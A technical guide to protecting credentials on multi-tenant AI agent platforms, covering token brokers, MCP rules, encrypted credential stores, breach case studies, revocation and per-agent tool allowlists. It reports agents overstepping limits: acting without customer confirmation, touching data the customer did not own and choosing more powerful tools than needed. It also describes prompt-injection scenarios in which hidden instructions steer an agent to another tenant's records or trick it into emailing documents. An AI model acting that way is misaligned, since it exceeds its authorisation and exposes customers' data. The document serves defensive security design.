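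Hartman recommends minting wherever a service supports it and discourages wrapping, because if revocation fails, the agent keeps a secret that works indefinitely. Posta thinks this preference is backward for most companies today and would rather agents had no tokens at all, because an agent might leak its token through a prompt injection or by accident, or pass it on because that seemed to help with the task.

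Hartman's main argument against the proxy is speed. Every call through it makes two network trips instead of one, while minting adds one request per token, and the agent can use each token for many calls. Neither author gives measurements. But on a platform that already sends every tool call through a gateway, the proxy adds no extra trip, because the gateway can attach the credential. The delay would also usually be small compared with the time a language model takes to choose its next call. Minting still has an advantage for agents that move large files or make thousands of calls in a row.

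Posta's case is stronger on leakage. Minting relies on DPoP to make stolen tokens useless, which works only if the authorization server binds the token to a key and the outside service checks the proof on each request. Posta says that GitHub's personal tokens, API keys and most OAuth tokens from online software services have no such check. Without that check, anyone who obtains a minted token can use it until it expires.

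Even with a proxy, the agent needs some credential so that the broker can recognise it. In Hartman's version this is a session token, which a thief might use to send requests through the proxy. But the platform runs the proxy, so it can require DPoP there regardless of what outside services support. Sweeney's protocol uses this arrangement, with the agent holding a key-bound token that only the broker accepts and the broker calling the outside service with the stored credential.

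A broker failure affects both models. Hartman counts only the proxy as a single point of failure, but the minting service is one too, after a delay. If the minting service fails, agents can keep using their existing tokens until they expire, so with five-minute tokens all agents will have stopped within five minutes.

Compromise of the component that delivers credentials is more serious than an outage, and Hartman rates it as critical. An attacker who controls that component can read credentials as they pass through. If a broker mints tokens, the attacker can do this only when a token is created, whereas a proxy handles a working credential on every call. Posta concedes that a gateway's database of users' tokens becomes a valuable target. Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI providers. Attackers planted code that stole credentials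 from machines running the affected versions, and Hartman says the campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of data and affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

A proxy can revoke access faster than a system that mints tokens. Outside services may cache a token's validity, so a minted token can keep working for a while after it is cancelled. A proxy checks each call itself, so Sweeney can require the broker to disable a revoked token within one second and every token derived from it within five.

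If a service offers only API keys, the broker can't mint credentials for it, so the platform must either use a proxy or hand over the key. Hartman falls back on the proxy here too.

For a multi-tenant platform, the proxy is therefore the better default for outside services, and it can still use short-lived tokens. Posta describes a gateway that exchanges the agent's incoming token for one the outside service accepts, then attaches the new token to the request. The agent never receives the new token, and an attacker who intercepts it at the gateway has only minutes to use it. Issuing tokens directly to the agent makes most sense inside the platform, where the operators can make their own services check DPoP, and for large cloud providers that support temporary credentials well.

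### Keeping credentials from the model

Kasselman and colleagues take a position between Hartman and Posta. They say the model must not have access to any credential, but the program that runs it must have one that expires and is cryptographically tied to the agent's identifier. The distinction between model and program is clear when the program only passes text back and forth, but it largely disappears if the model can write code that runs beside the program, as in Anthropic's earlier design.

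Benkovich and Valkov separate the agent from its tools' secrets with containers, which are isolated compartments on one machine. The agent's program and each tool server run in their own containers, with separate files and processes. The platform puts a tool's secret only in that tool's container, so the agent can call the tool but can't open the file that holds the secret. This protects the secret from the model without a central proxy, though a compromised tool server still exposes its own secret.

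Kasselman and colleagues also warn against treating a click in the agent's own window as authorization. If an action needs the user's approval, the authorization server has to obtain it, for example by sending a request to the user's phone, and record it in the grant.

None of this is a finished standard. Kasselman and colleagues published version 03, the last under the draft's original name, on 6 July 2026. The task force's working group on identities for programs, WIMSE, has since adopted the work and replaced that draft with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the draft, so its requirements may still change. Hartman's draft expired on 30 September 2026. Most of the parts are much older than either draft. *Assembly Required*, from the identity professionals' association IDPro, attributes the problem to "an assembly gap", not a lack of standards.

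### What MCP forbids and what it leaves open

An MCP tool server often has to call another service. The July 2026 version of the protocol forbids the server from forwarding the token it received from the agent, although that would be the simplest approach. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to name the target server when it asks for a token, and requires the server to refuse tokens meant for other recipients. To call another service, the tool server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server.

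Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* gives several reasons not to forward tokens between services. Forwarding can bypass limits that the tool server should enforce, such as a cap on the number of requests. The next service's log may show the wrong caller. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

The July version also keeps clients from mixing up their credentials for different authorization servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies that a client must store its own credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and must not use them with another. If a tool moves to a new authorization server, the client has to register again.

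These rules separate services from one another, but they don't separate tenants. A tool server could reject every misdirected token, never forward a token, and still use a single key of its own to fetch data for all 40 tenants.

Tool servers have often worked with a single key. In November 2025, the software blogger peteski22 (2025) found in *MCPs identity crisis* that the official servers from Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each took one fixed credential at startup. The blogger thought this was a rational response, since the rules forbade forwarding and no standard existed for passing on the user's identity. For such a server, the platform can start a separate copy for each tenant with that tenant's credential. The hypothetical platform would run 40 copies, because a single copy for everyone would recreate the shared database account.

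A server that connects clients to another company's service can have a related weakness if it uses one fixed client ID with that company for all its users. Once a user has approved that ID, the company may skip the consent prompt next time, even if the request comes from a different, malicious client. Model Context Protocol therefore requires the server to get the user's consent for each client before it contacts the other company.

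The rules may change again soon. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among five priorities for coming versions. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced two releases a year, so a platform can expect to recheck its token handling about every six months.

### When a supplier issues only one key

Suppose a delivery company gives the platform a single API key that can look up parcels for any of the 40 tenants' customers. Issuing a separate token to each tenant and agent within the platform doesn't limit what that key can access.

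The operators should first ask the company for a separate sub-account or key for each tenant. Failing that, each tenant may be able to open its own account and connect it to the platform. If neither is possible, the gateway should hold the shared key and attach it to requests, so that no agent has it. The gateway also has to set the customer account from the agent's verified identity. A hijacked agent can then look up only its own tenant's parcels.

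Someone who steals the key can still look up everyone's data, so the key has to remain in the inventory as a shared credential. The operators can reduce the damage by asking the supplier to accept the key only from the gateway's network address. If the key gives access only to public information, such as exchange rates, a theft would mainly cost the platform money.

### Staff who administer several tenants

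A consultant may be authorised to manage tenants 3, 7 and 12, and it is easy to make the mistake of issuing one token that covers all three. An instruction hidden in one of tenant 7's support tickets could then direct the agent to tenant 12's records, and the service would accept the request as authorised.

The consultant should have to choose a tenant before starting an agent, and the agent should get tokens only for that tenant. Separate issuers enforce this, because tenant 7's issuer cannot sign for tenant 12. Carleton also requires services to always read an identifier together with its issuer, because the consultant might be user-3381 at tenant 7 while somebody else is user-3381 at tenant 12.

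Some jobs span tenants, such as comparing ticket volumes across all three. The platform can run one agent per tenant and combine the numbers in ordinary code. If a model has to write the final comparison, it should run without any tenant's credentials, since text from one tenant may contain instructions.

### Sharing a connection inside one tenant

Tenant 7's support, billing and reporting agents could all use one connection to the company's customer database. This doesn't breach the separation between tenants, and many companies will want it because, as Carleton explains, the person who creates an agent often isn't allowed to issue credentials for the systems it needs. If every new agent has to wait for an administrator, people will reuse a credential that already works.

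Some products now support sharing connections between users. With Tasklet's *Shared connections* (2026), a company can connect a system once and share the connection with chosen colleagues or the whole organisation, who can then add it to any agent they use. In Composio's *Shared connections*, connections are private by default. A shared connection has a list of who may use it, and a session can use it only if the developer explicitly attaches it.

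Composio's list contains user identifiers, and one suggested use is a single account that every user of an application can call. If that application serves several customers, the list could include users from different tenants. A platform that uses this feature has to check that everyone on a connection's list belongs to the same tenant.

When agents within a tenant share a credential, it is harder to tell who did what. The customer database's log lists the support agent and the billing agent under one account, so it can't show which of them changed a record. Matching times and requests against the gateway's log may identify the agent, but not if a thief used the credential without going through the gateway. Human users also become harder to tell apart. Anthropic's *Add connections* states that when an administrator connects a service to Claude for a team channel, anyone in the channel can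 use that connection. Anthropic advises administrators to create a dedicated account for the agent in each service, and not to connect a personal login or reuse a shared bot key. The service's log then at least separates the agent's actions from those of employees.

Revoking the shared connection stops all three agents, so the operators may hesitate, which gives an attacker more time. They could block only the support agent at the gateway, but that wouldn't stop someone who has stolen the credential.

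The shared connection also needs every permission that any of the three agents uses, so anyone who steals its credential gets all of them. A shared connection is reasonable if it can only read data that all three agents are allowed to see. If it can issue refunds or send email, the agents that do those things should have their own accounts.

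## Protecting the store that holds every tenant's credentials

If every agent on the hypothetical platform has its own credential, the platform has 120 secrets to protect, and it will probably keep them in one credential store. Even if agents use short-lived tokens, the platform usually still has to store longer-lived secrets, such as refresh tokens or API keys, to get each new token from an outside service.

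Separate credentials don't stop an attacker who can read the whole store, because that attacker can use each tenant's credential to access that tenant's data.

An agent platform can't protect its stored tokens by hashing them, as it would passwords. A service can store only the hash of a password because it can check a login by hashing what the user enters and comparing the two hashes. But an agent platform has to send each token to the outside service in its original form. Its store must therefore keep every token recoverable, and an attacker who controls the store may be able to recover them too.

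### The Composio breach of May 2026

Composio connects agents to outside applications, so its store holds tokens for the accounts of its customers' users. On 21 May 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems. The details below come from its bulletin, which it updated over the following six days (Composio, 2026).

The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until one worked against an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report failures in its connectors, the programs that link to outside applications. The attacker used it to get elevated access to the automated systems that repair connectors, then registered malicious tool definitions in the environment where Composio runs tools, and eventually could run any code there.

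A tool that reports failures shouldn't need a path to systems that change connectors, and Composio doesn't explain why this one had one. Tighter control over who could register tools might also have stopped the attacker before they could run code.

The attacker obtained 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and between one and five connections for each of two dozen other connectors. Some belonged to Composio's own test accounts. Composio put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it had roughly 1.7 million. The company said it did not know the impact beyond the connections it had listed.

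One stolen GitHub token belonged to Composio itself and gave access to its production code. Composio obfuscated the code so that the attacker couldn't study it for weaknesses, and took its dashboard offline while it obfuscated the code for its sign-in systems. The attacker also took over some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into auxiliary systems that let staff sign in through an emailed link.

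The attacker probably also reached a cache containing 5,241 Composio API keys. Customers' programs use these keys to call Composio, which then acts through the connected accounts. A thief with one of these keys could use a customer's connections without breaking into the store. Until the breach, Composio's interface could also return access tokens if a customer had turned masking off. Composio now withholds them from everyone.

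Composio had tightened the design further by September. It keeps only hashes of its own API keys and decrypts an outside token only for the duration of a call (O'Leary, 2026, *Two questions every security review asks us*). Composio also recommends that customers with their own tenants create a separate project for each one, since a project's key and connections don't work in another project.

### Drift, Klue and OpenCode

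Attackers have reached stores of this kind at several other companies. Salesloft makes Drift, a sales chat agent that customers connect to systems such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services and took customers' OAuth tokens. The attacker used the tokens to steal records from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and searched the records for passwords and cloud keys that might open more systems. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

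CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain how the attacker got into its GitHub account or moved from there to AWS. According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the attacker reached AWS using deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. SpecterOps also points out that each customer who enabled Drift had in effect extended its own security boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without realizing it.

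Klue, a market intelligence platform, held similar tokens. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on 11 June an attacker used a compromised GitHub token to add code that collected customers' credentials to the service that handles Klue's integrations. Encrypting the stored tokens would not have stopped this, because the service has to handle them in usable form. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, could not determine how the attacker got the GitHub token. Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* reports that Klue traced the incident to a credential created for a limited pilot project in 2022.

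OpenCode makes a programming tool, and its hosted Console service stores teams' API keys for AI providers. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that an attacker reached these keys in October 2026 through an old system that OpenCode was about to retire. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that users found charges of up to $1,700 on their provider accounts, some before OpenCode had warned anyone.

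| Service | What was stored | How access began | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | OAuth tokens for Salesforce, email and other services | Salesloft's GitHub account; how the attacker entered it is unknown | More than 700 organisations, potentially |
| Klue, June 2026 | OAuth tokens for Salesforce and other services | A compromised GitHub token; how the attacker got it is unknown | More than a dozen confirmed |
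| OpenCode Console, October 2026 | API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | An old system; how the attacker entered it is undisclosed | 1.4% of Console users; number undisclosed |

The Klue figure comes from *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a notice from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator. The last column mixes potential, confirmed and proportional counts, so it isn't a fair ranking.

The attackers in the Drift and Klue attacks got in through each company's code repository, so the inventory of who can add or replace credentials should also list who can change the store's code. The OpenCode breach is a reason to also list old systems that still hold a copy of the credentials, even those due to shut down next month.

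### Envelope encryption

Encrypting the store protects the credentials in a stolen backup, but it does much less against an attacker who controls the program that decrypts them. Posta compares three ways of keeping the key by how much of the store that attacker can read. Solo.io sells the gateway Posta uses as the example, so it has an interest in readers choosing the most elaborate of the three. Posta offers no measurements, but the argument is mostly about who holds which permission, which readers can check without the product.

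All three use envelope encryption, which has two layers of keys. For each credential *c*, the store creates a new data key *d*. It then saves two items:

- *E*(*d*, *c*), the credential encrypted with the data key;
- *E*(*m*, *d*), the data key encrypted with a master key *m*.

To read the credential, the store must use *m* to recover *d*, and then *d* to recover *c*. The master key encrypts only data keys, which are 32 bytes long, so the operators can keep the master key in a separate service that never receives a credential.

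Each encrypted item also carries a label that names the user and the outside service. The label isn't secret, but decryption fails if it has changed, so one user's encrypted token won't work in another user's row. Posta derives the user's part of the label from the `sub` claim in the user's token. Two tenants may use the same subject identifier, so a multi-tenant platform should add the issuer to the label.

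### A master key beside the store

The easiest place to keep the master key is in the store's own configuration. Posta's example uses Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. The key is kept in a Kubernetes secret, and the store reads it once at startup.

Someone who steals only the database gets nothing usable, but an attacker who compromises the store process also gets the master key and can decrypt every tenant's credentials on another computer. A Kubernetes cluster administrator, or a thief with a backup that contains the key, can do the same. The logs would show no decryptions, because these happen in the process's own memory or on the attacker's machine. Changing the master key later doesn't protect copies already taken, so the only remedy is to revoke the credentials themselves. Posta considers this arrangement unfit for production.

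### A key service that the store may call freely

A key management service (KMS) encrypts and decrypts on request but never releases the master key. The store sends the KMS an encrypted data key with the label, and the KMS returns the decrypted data key.

A compromised store process can still read every credential, because it has permission to request any decryption. But the attacker has to stay connected and make a call for each row, and AWS's service logs every call with the label. Operators can also stop the theft by withdrawing the store's permission.

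Posta warns that the limits on call rates are high and that an attacker can steal credentials before anyone responds. The hypothetical platform has only 120 credentials, so an attacker making one call per second would have them all in two minutes. The log would then be more useful for working out what to revoke than for preventing the loss.

Decoy credentials can give an earlier warning. Hartman proposes storing canary credentials that no agent ever uses, so that any access to one triggers an alert and ends the session. An attacker working through the whole table will eventually decrypt one.

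The log is less detailed when more credentials share a data key. O'Leary describes a design in which the KMS protects one key per project instead of one per token. An attacker could then decrypt all of a project's tokens after a single KMS call, and the log would identify the project but not which tokens the attacker read.

Posta explains that the KMS can't check whose request each decryption is for, because it authenticates the store, not the user. A fixed policy can limit the store to one constant label, but not to a label that changes with the user making each request.

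A constant label is still enough to separate tenants. The hypothetical platform could run 40 store processes, each with its own cloud identity and permission to decrypt only its own tenant's rows. An attacker who compromised one process would get one tenant's credentials. But the operators would have 40 services to maintain, and anyone who controlled the system that deploys them could still reach all 40.

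### A separate grant for each decryption

In Posta's strictest arrangement, the store has no standing permission to decrypt. It needs a grant, a temporary permission in the KMS, which a separate broker creates for one request:

1. The gateway receives a tool call with the user's token. It signs a short statement that names the user and the outside service, works once and expires after about 30 seconds.
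2. The store finds the encrypted credential and sends the user's token and the gateway's statement to the broker.
3. The broker verifies both, applies its policy and works out the user's label for itself.
4. If the request passes, the broker creates a grant that lets the store decrypt rows with that label.
5. The store decrypts the credential and hands it to the gateway, which calls the outside service. The broker then cancels the grant.

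The broker has no copy of the encrypted credentials and no permission to decrypt them, so compromising it alone doesn't let an attacker read any credentials. An attacker who also controls the store can read everything, as with the freely callable key service. The gateway also handles credentials in usable form, so a compromised gateway would expose whatever passed through it.

A compromised store process can read only the credentials that live requests need. Posta's conclusion that it can't decrypt in bulk is true only at any one moment, because an attacker can save each credential as it passes through, and nearly every agent will make a call over several weeks. Code like that added at Klue would collect tokens this way. The attacker at Salesloft was in its systems for months, long enough to do this.

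Decryptions would look normal in the KMS log because each one served a real request. Only an attempt to decrypt without a grant would appear as a refusal. But the operators could use the KMS log and the broker's own record to identify which credentials the store had decrypted since the compromise began, and the rest would probably be safe. Hartman usefully adds that the platform should issue no credentials while the audit log is unavailable.

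This protection fails if decrypted credentials collect somewhere else. Hartman requires the component that delivers credentials to erase each one immediately after use. A cache like Composio's would put thousands of keys within the attacker's reach, no matter how secure the main store was.

Grants also have drawbacks. Posta concedes that they add delay, code and a new component to secure. AWS warns that a change to a grant may take a moment to apply everywhere. It also allows 50,000 grants on one key, so a platform that created a 30-second grant for each request would hit the limit at about 1,700 requests per second. Posta has since proposed a variant because this design stops scaling. The details are also easy to get wrong. AWS's *Grant best practices* recommends requiring the whole label to match, whereas Posta's grants require only part of it to match.

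When an agent runs on a schedule, such as a nightly reporting agent, no user is present, so the broker has no user's token to verify. The operators could have the broker check the agent's signed identity and schedule instead. If they let the store decrypt reporting credentials without such a check, a third of the hypothetical platform's credentials would lose the protection.

Posta thinks many deployments can reasonably stop at a key management service (KMS) with good alerts. For a platform with many customers, the KMS should be the minimum. Grants, or separate store processes for each tenant, are justified when a theft from all tenants at once would do more harm than the operators could repair by revoking tokens.

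### Keys that customers hold

Some platforms let customers keep the master key in their own cloud account. How much protection this provides depends on where decryption happens.

Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes an option for Claude workspaces that also covers the vaults in its agent service. The customer creates the key, permits Anthropic to use it, and can withdraw that permission. The customer's cloud account logs each use. While the permission stands, Anthropic still requests decryptions, so an attacker inside its systems might be able to request them too, as with a freely callable key service.

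Composio offers a stronger version. According to O'Leary, only a proxy in the customer's cloud handles the credentials in usable form, while Composio still runs the rest of the service. An attacker who broke into Composio could not read those credentials, but might still be able to send calls through the proxy unless the customer's side checked them.

AWS also allows the key to stay outside its cloud. In an external key store, a proxy passes each request to a key manager outside AWS. This changes who keeps the key, but a program with permission to request decryptions can still do so.

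This control increases the customer's risk of losing data. If the key is lost or destroyed, Anthropic can't recover the data it protected. The choice is permanent for each workspace, so changing keys means creating a new workspace and migrating to it. Managed agent memory stops working, and each use of the key adds a little delay. The key doesn't protect caches, data that lasts less than 24 hours or anything written before the customer enabled it.

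Withdrawing the key can also be a slow and blunt remedy. At Anthropic it can take up to an hour to have its full effect. O'Leary says that in Composio's version every credential stops working immediately, but that applies only to the encrypted copies in the store. If an attacker has already taken a decrypted token, the outside service will accept it until someone revokes it there.

### What an attacker could take from the 40-tenant platform

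If each of the hypothetical platform's 120 credentials covers one agent's four tools, the full store covers 480 tenant-tool pairs. In this example, an attacker controls the store process for an hour, during which nine agents from six tenants make calls.

With free use of the KMS, an attacker who makes *r* decryption calls per second and is cut off after *t* seconds gets 4 × *r* × *t* pairs, up to 480. At one call per second, the operators would have to cut the attacker off within 30 seconds to limit the loss to 120 pairs. With grants, the attacker gets four pairs for each different agent that makes a call, however fast the attacker works.

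| Arrangement | Pairs from a stolen database alone | Pairs from an hour in a store process | What the decryption log would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key beside the store | 0 | 480 | Nothing |
| KMS with free use | 0 | 480 | 120 decryptions in a burst |
| KMS with free use, one store process per tenant | 0 | 12 | Three decryptions, all for one tenant |
| A grant for each decryption | 0 | 36 | Decryptions for nine agents, all apparently normal |
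| Ten tenants decrypt in their own proxies; KMS with free use for the rest | 0 | 360 | 90 decryptions in a burst |

The zeros assume that the thief didn't also get a backup containing the master key.

The figure of 36 covers six tenants, so grants do not confine this attacker to one tenant. It would rise to 480 if the attacker stayed until all 120 agents had made a call. Running one process per tenant does confine the attacker to one tenant, although compromising the deployment system would again expose everything.

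### Revoking credentials after a theft

Once an attacker has copied a credential, the operators have to get the outside service to stop accepting it, since changes to the platform's own store won't disable the copy. They should write the procedure down and rehearse it on a test tenant, because the order of the steps matters.

1. Remove the attacker from the store. On the morning Salesforce alerted it, Klue shut down the affected parts of its integration service and disabled the compromised GitHub tokens as well as replacing its OAuth credentials. If the attacker's code is still running, it will collect the replacements too.
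2. List every credential that the compromised component could have read, including those with no sign of theft. Google's first report on Drift concerned the Salesforce connection. Two days later Larsen and colleagues told customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.
3. Revoke each credential at the service that accepts it. For OAuth this includes the refresh token, which could otherwise produce new access tokens. FINRA also advised firms to end active sessions.
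4. Ask the account owner or the outside service to revoke anything the platform can't.
5. Issue replacements and have users reconnect.
6. Try the old credentials and confirm that the service rejects them.
7. Search the outside services' logs from the earliest possible theft until the revocation took effect. The data that the attacker read may contain passwords and keys, and those need replacing as well.

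The security company Safeguard advised OpenCode's users to follow a different order, creating the new keys before revoking the old ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That avoids an interruption and makes sense for a key that is only possibly exposed. If someone is already spending money or copying records with the key, the operators should revoke it at once and accept the interruption.

The log search in step 7 needs to cover the volume and type of queries as well as strange sign-ins, because the queries are the better sign of an attack. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes attackers who copied Salesforce records in bulk without triggering the usual sign-in warnings, and reports that Klue's attacker used stolen credentials the same way. At Drift's customers, the attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

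Composio told its customers that deleting a connection might leave a working token at the outside service, and its advice was "Rotate, don't just delete." In September, deletion still didn't request revocation by default. O'Leary says that developers have to request it with an extra setting, and that some services don't support revocation. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* warns OpenCode users that removing a key from Console leaves it active at the AI provider.

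The platform can't revoke some credentials itself. Composio revoked tokens across about 100 connectors and put the share of connections it couldn't revoke at under 5%. Google, for example, refused to revoke some tokens for applications that a customer's administrator had approved, so the administrator had to remove the application. Composio could revoke API keys on only seven connectors. It asked more than 50 outside providers to find and cancel exposed credentials themselves. The inventory should therefore have another column for who can revoke each credential and how.

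The person who has to revoke a compromised token may never have dealt with the company that lost it. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) explained to Hyperagent's users how to secure their accounts after a breach at Composio, its supplier. Mintlify, another Composio customer, ended its integrations and began looking for a safer way to restore them. A platform needs contact details for an administrator at each tenant and a prepared message explaining what to revoke and where.

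Mass revocation also stops legitimate work. Composio deleted every API key created before 11 p.m. on 22 May, about 18 hours after it first warned that keys might have leaked. Customers who hadn't created a new key by then lost service. Composio also restricted keys to network addresses the customer had used in the two weeks before the incident, so someone with a valid key but a new address got an error. The disruption was defensible because Composio didn't know which keys the attacker had.

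On the hypothetical platform, revoking every credential stops 120 agents. With a reliable decryption log from the grant arrangement, the operators might need to revoke only nine credentials. Without that log, they can start by revoking the credentials that can issue refunds or send email, then restore service one tenant at a time. If all the agents shared one credential, the operators could not revoke or restore access selectively.

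Limits at the outside service can reduce the damage done before anyone revokes a key. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock recommends a separate key for each project and a spending cap set at the provider.

A platform that expects to rely on AI during an incident should apply beforehand for access to models with fewer restrictions for verified defenders. OpenCode's engineers wanted AI models to analyse the attacker's code, but the models refused because the code triggered their safety filters. Infobae reports that the team could proceed only after gaining access to an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders less restrictive models.

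## Writing and enforcing a tool allowlist for each agent

On the hypothetical platform, an allowlist reduces the number of tools a hijacked agent can use within its own tenant from 12 to four, but only if the list's entries are precise and the gateway refuses every call they don't allow.

### What an entry contains

Each allowlist entry needs the ten fields in the table below, which shows the full allowlist for tenant 7's support agent. An employee starts this agent from an open case, so the gateway can identify the customer from the case instead of relying on the model.

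| Field | Read customer | Search tickets | Reply to ticket | Send email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | tenant-7 | tenant-7 | tenant-7 | tenant-7 |
| Agent | agent/5c20 | agent/5c20 | agent/5c20 | agent/5c20 |
| Tool server | Records | Tickets | Tickets | Mail |
| Tool and version | get_customer 2.1 | search_tickets 1.4 | reply_to_ticket 1.4 | send_email 3.0 |
| Permitted operations | Read | Read | Add a reply | Send |
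| Argument limits | Customer on the open case; contact details and orders only | Same customer; at most 20 results | The open case; no attachments | Address on that customer's record; no copies or attachments; one message per case |
| Credential | Token with customers.read | Token with tickets.read | Token with tickets.reply | This agent's own mail account |
| Approval for each call | No | No | No | Yes |
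| Owner | Tenant 7's support manager | Tenant 7's support manager | Tenant 7's support manager | Tenant 7's support manager |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |

The credential field holds a label, as in the inventory. The version ties each entry to the reviewed tool definition, so a changed definition needs a new approval. Restricting each tool to tenant 7's data requires further checks on the tool's arguments.

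A vague list for the same agent might read "customer system, tickets, email", with no owner or expiry date. It would let the agent export the whole customer table, delete tickets and email any address. If the customer system later gained a bulk-export tool, nobody could tell from the list whether the agent was supposed to have it.

Argument limits and approvals matter because agents often misuse tools they are meant to have, and a list of tool names alone can't catch that. *LeanGuard* (2026), a study that includes customer-service agents, counted 572 tool calls that lacked proper authorization. In 338 of them the agent changed something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it acted on something the customer didn't own (some calls did both).

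Some tools need tighter conditions. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives a sample rule for bank transfers in which the permission expires after one transfer or 30 seconds. The agent must also already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must come from a source the rule's author trusts, such as the user's own request.

### From the task to the list

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls for "least agency" in its Top 10 for agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, this means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. OWASP also calls for strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight.

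The person writing the list should therefore start from the agent's task, before looking at the available tools. To explain a late refund, the support agent needs three tools, one each to find the customer's order, read earlier messages and reply. It needs email only for customers who can't sign in to read a ticket reply. It doesn't need the refund tool, even though the question is about a refund.

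Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and changing data, and describes how permissions grow when teams don't separate them. A team gives an agent read access, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and then grants it broader access than the fixes require.

Individual users may not be the right people to write these rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that users' rules blocked less overreach than either alternative it tested, though they led to fewer permission prompts than asking a person during the work.

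Operators can then compare the draft allowlist with real use. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes a log-only mode, in which the gateway records the calls it would have refused but lets them through. The trial list gives no protection in this mode, so operators should use a test tenant or keep an older list in force. They can also replay old sessions against the new rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found one plainly wrong rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool in sessions where the agent had completed its task correctly.

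Logs are useful for checking an allowlist but are a poor basis for writing one, because they can miss tools that an agent rarely needs. A month of logs might show no emails from the support agent because no customer was locked out that month. An allowlist based on those logs would omit email, and the agent would be unable to email the next customer who was locked out.

Logs also record access that the agent used but didn't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and did so much more often after a tool had failed. If the support agent exports the customer table because a search timed out, an allowlist copied from the log will include the export tool. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) found that training can reduce this unnecessary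 use of powerful tools, but the trained model still needed explicit instructions on unfamiliar interfaces.

Refusals in the log are ambiguous too. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and that an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery. In both cases, the person reviewing the log has to determine what the task requires.

### Individual lists and role groups

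On the hypothetical platform, listing four tools separately for each of 120 agents takes 480 entries. Three role groups of four tools each take only 12 entries, and each support agent gets all the tools in the support group.

In a decision record for a system of 29 specialised agents, HTT Brands (2026) chose a separate allowlist for each agent and banned wildcards. It decided against shared group lists mainly because a group such as "writers" gives some members tools they don't need. According to the record, individual lists take more work to set up, and a change to one tool can mean editing many files.

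Groups also give agents permissions that nobody meant to grant. Suppose tenant 12 wants its support agent to issue small refunds. If an engineer adds the refund tool to the support group, the other 39 tenants' support agents can issue refunds too.

Granting tools by label has the same weakness. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a gateway that shows each agent the tools whose labels match its role. If a role matches the label "payments", anyone who registers a new tool with that label gives it to every agent in that role. A wrong label can also let a dangerous tool past the rules.

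A platform with many similar agents would probably do best to generate each agent's list from a template. The engineers write the support agent's four entries once, and the platform fills in each tenant, credential and owner. When the engineers later change the template, the platform should propose a change to each of the 40 lists, which the tenant's owner can accept or decline. Tenant 12's refund tool then goes only on tenant 12's list.

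The same source should also generate the settings for every component that enforces the list. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives an example in which three teams maintain their own copies, and a new limit reaches two of the components but the third keeps the old one.

### Short lists that still allow too much

The HTT Brands record includes a sample list of six tools for its main coding agent. Five of them list, read, search, edit and delete files, and the sixth runs shell commands. A shell can do everything the other five can, and can usually start any program on the machine, so leaving other tools off the list restricts the agent very little. The record rates shell access as a critical risk. In the setup it describes, the allowlists are files in the user's home directory, and an agent with a shell might be able to rewrite them unless something else prevents it,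 so a platform should store its lists where no agent can write.

A general web-request tool is similarly broad, because an agent can send data to any server by putting the data in the URL it requests. A free-form database query can read every table the credential covers, and may be able to change them. The gateway can't reliably limit these queries by inspecting their text, because there are many ways to write the same query.

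Narrow tools are easier to control. The support agent can look up an order by its number instead of writing a query, and another agent can fetch an exchange rate from one fixed address. If an agent has to run code, it should do so in a container with no credentials and no open network access. The earlier calculation counts a shell as a single tenant-tool pair, even though a shell can run many different commands, so the calculation works only if the tools are narrow.

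Two harmless-looking tools can also be dangerous together. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* illustrates OWASP's tool misuse category with an invoice agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. The agent had good reason to read documents and send email, so an ordinary allowlist, which checks each call separately, would permit both.

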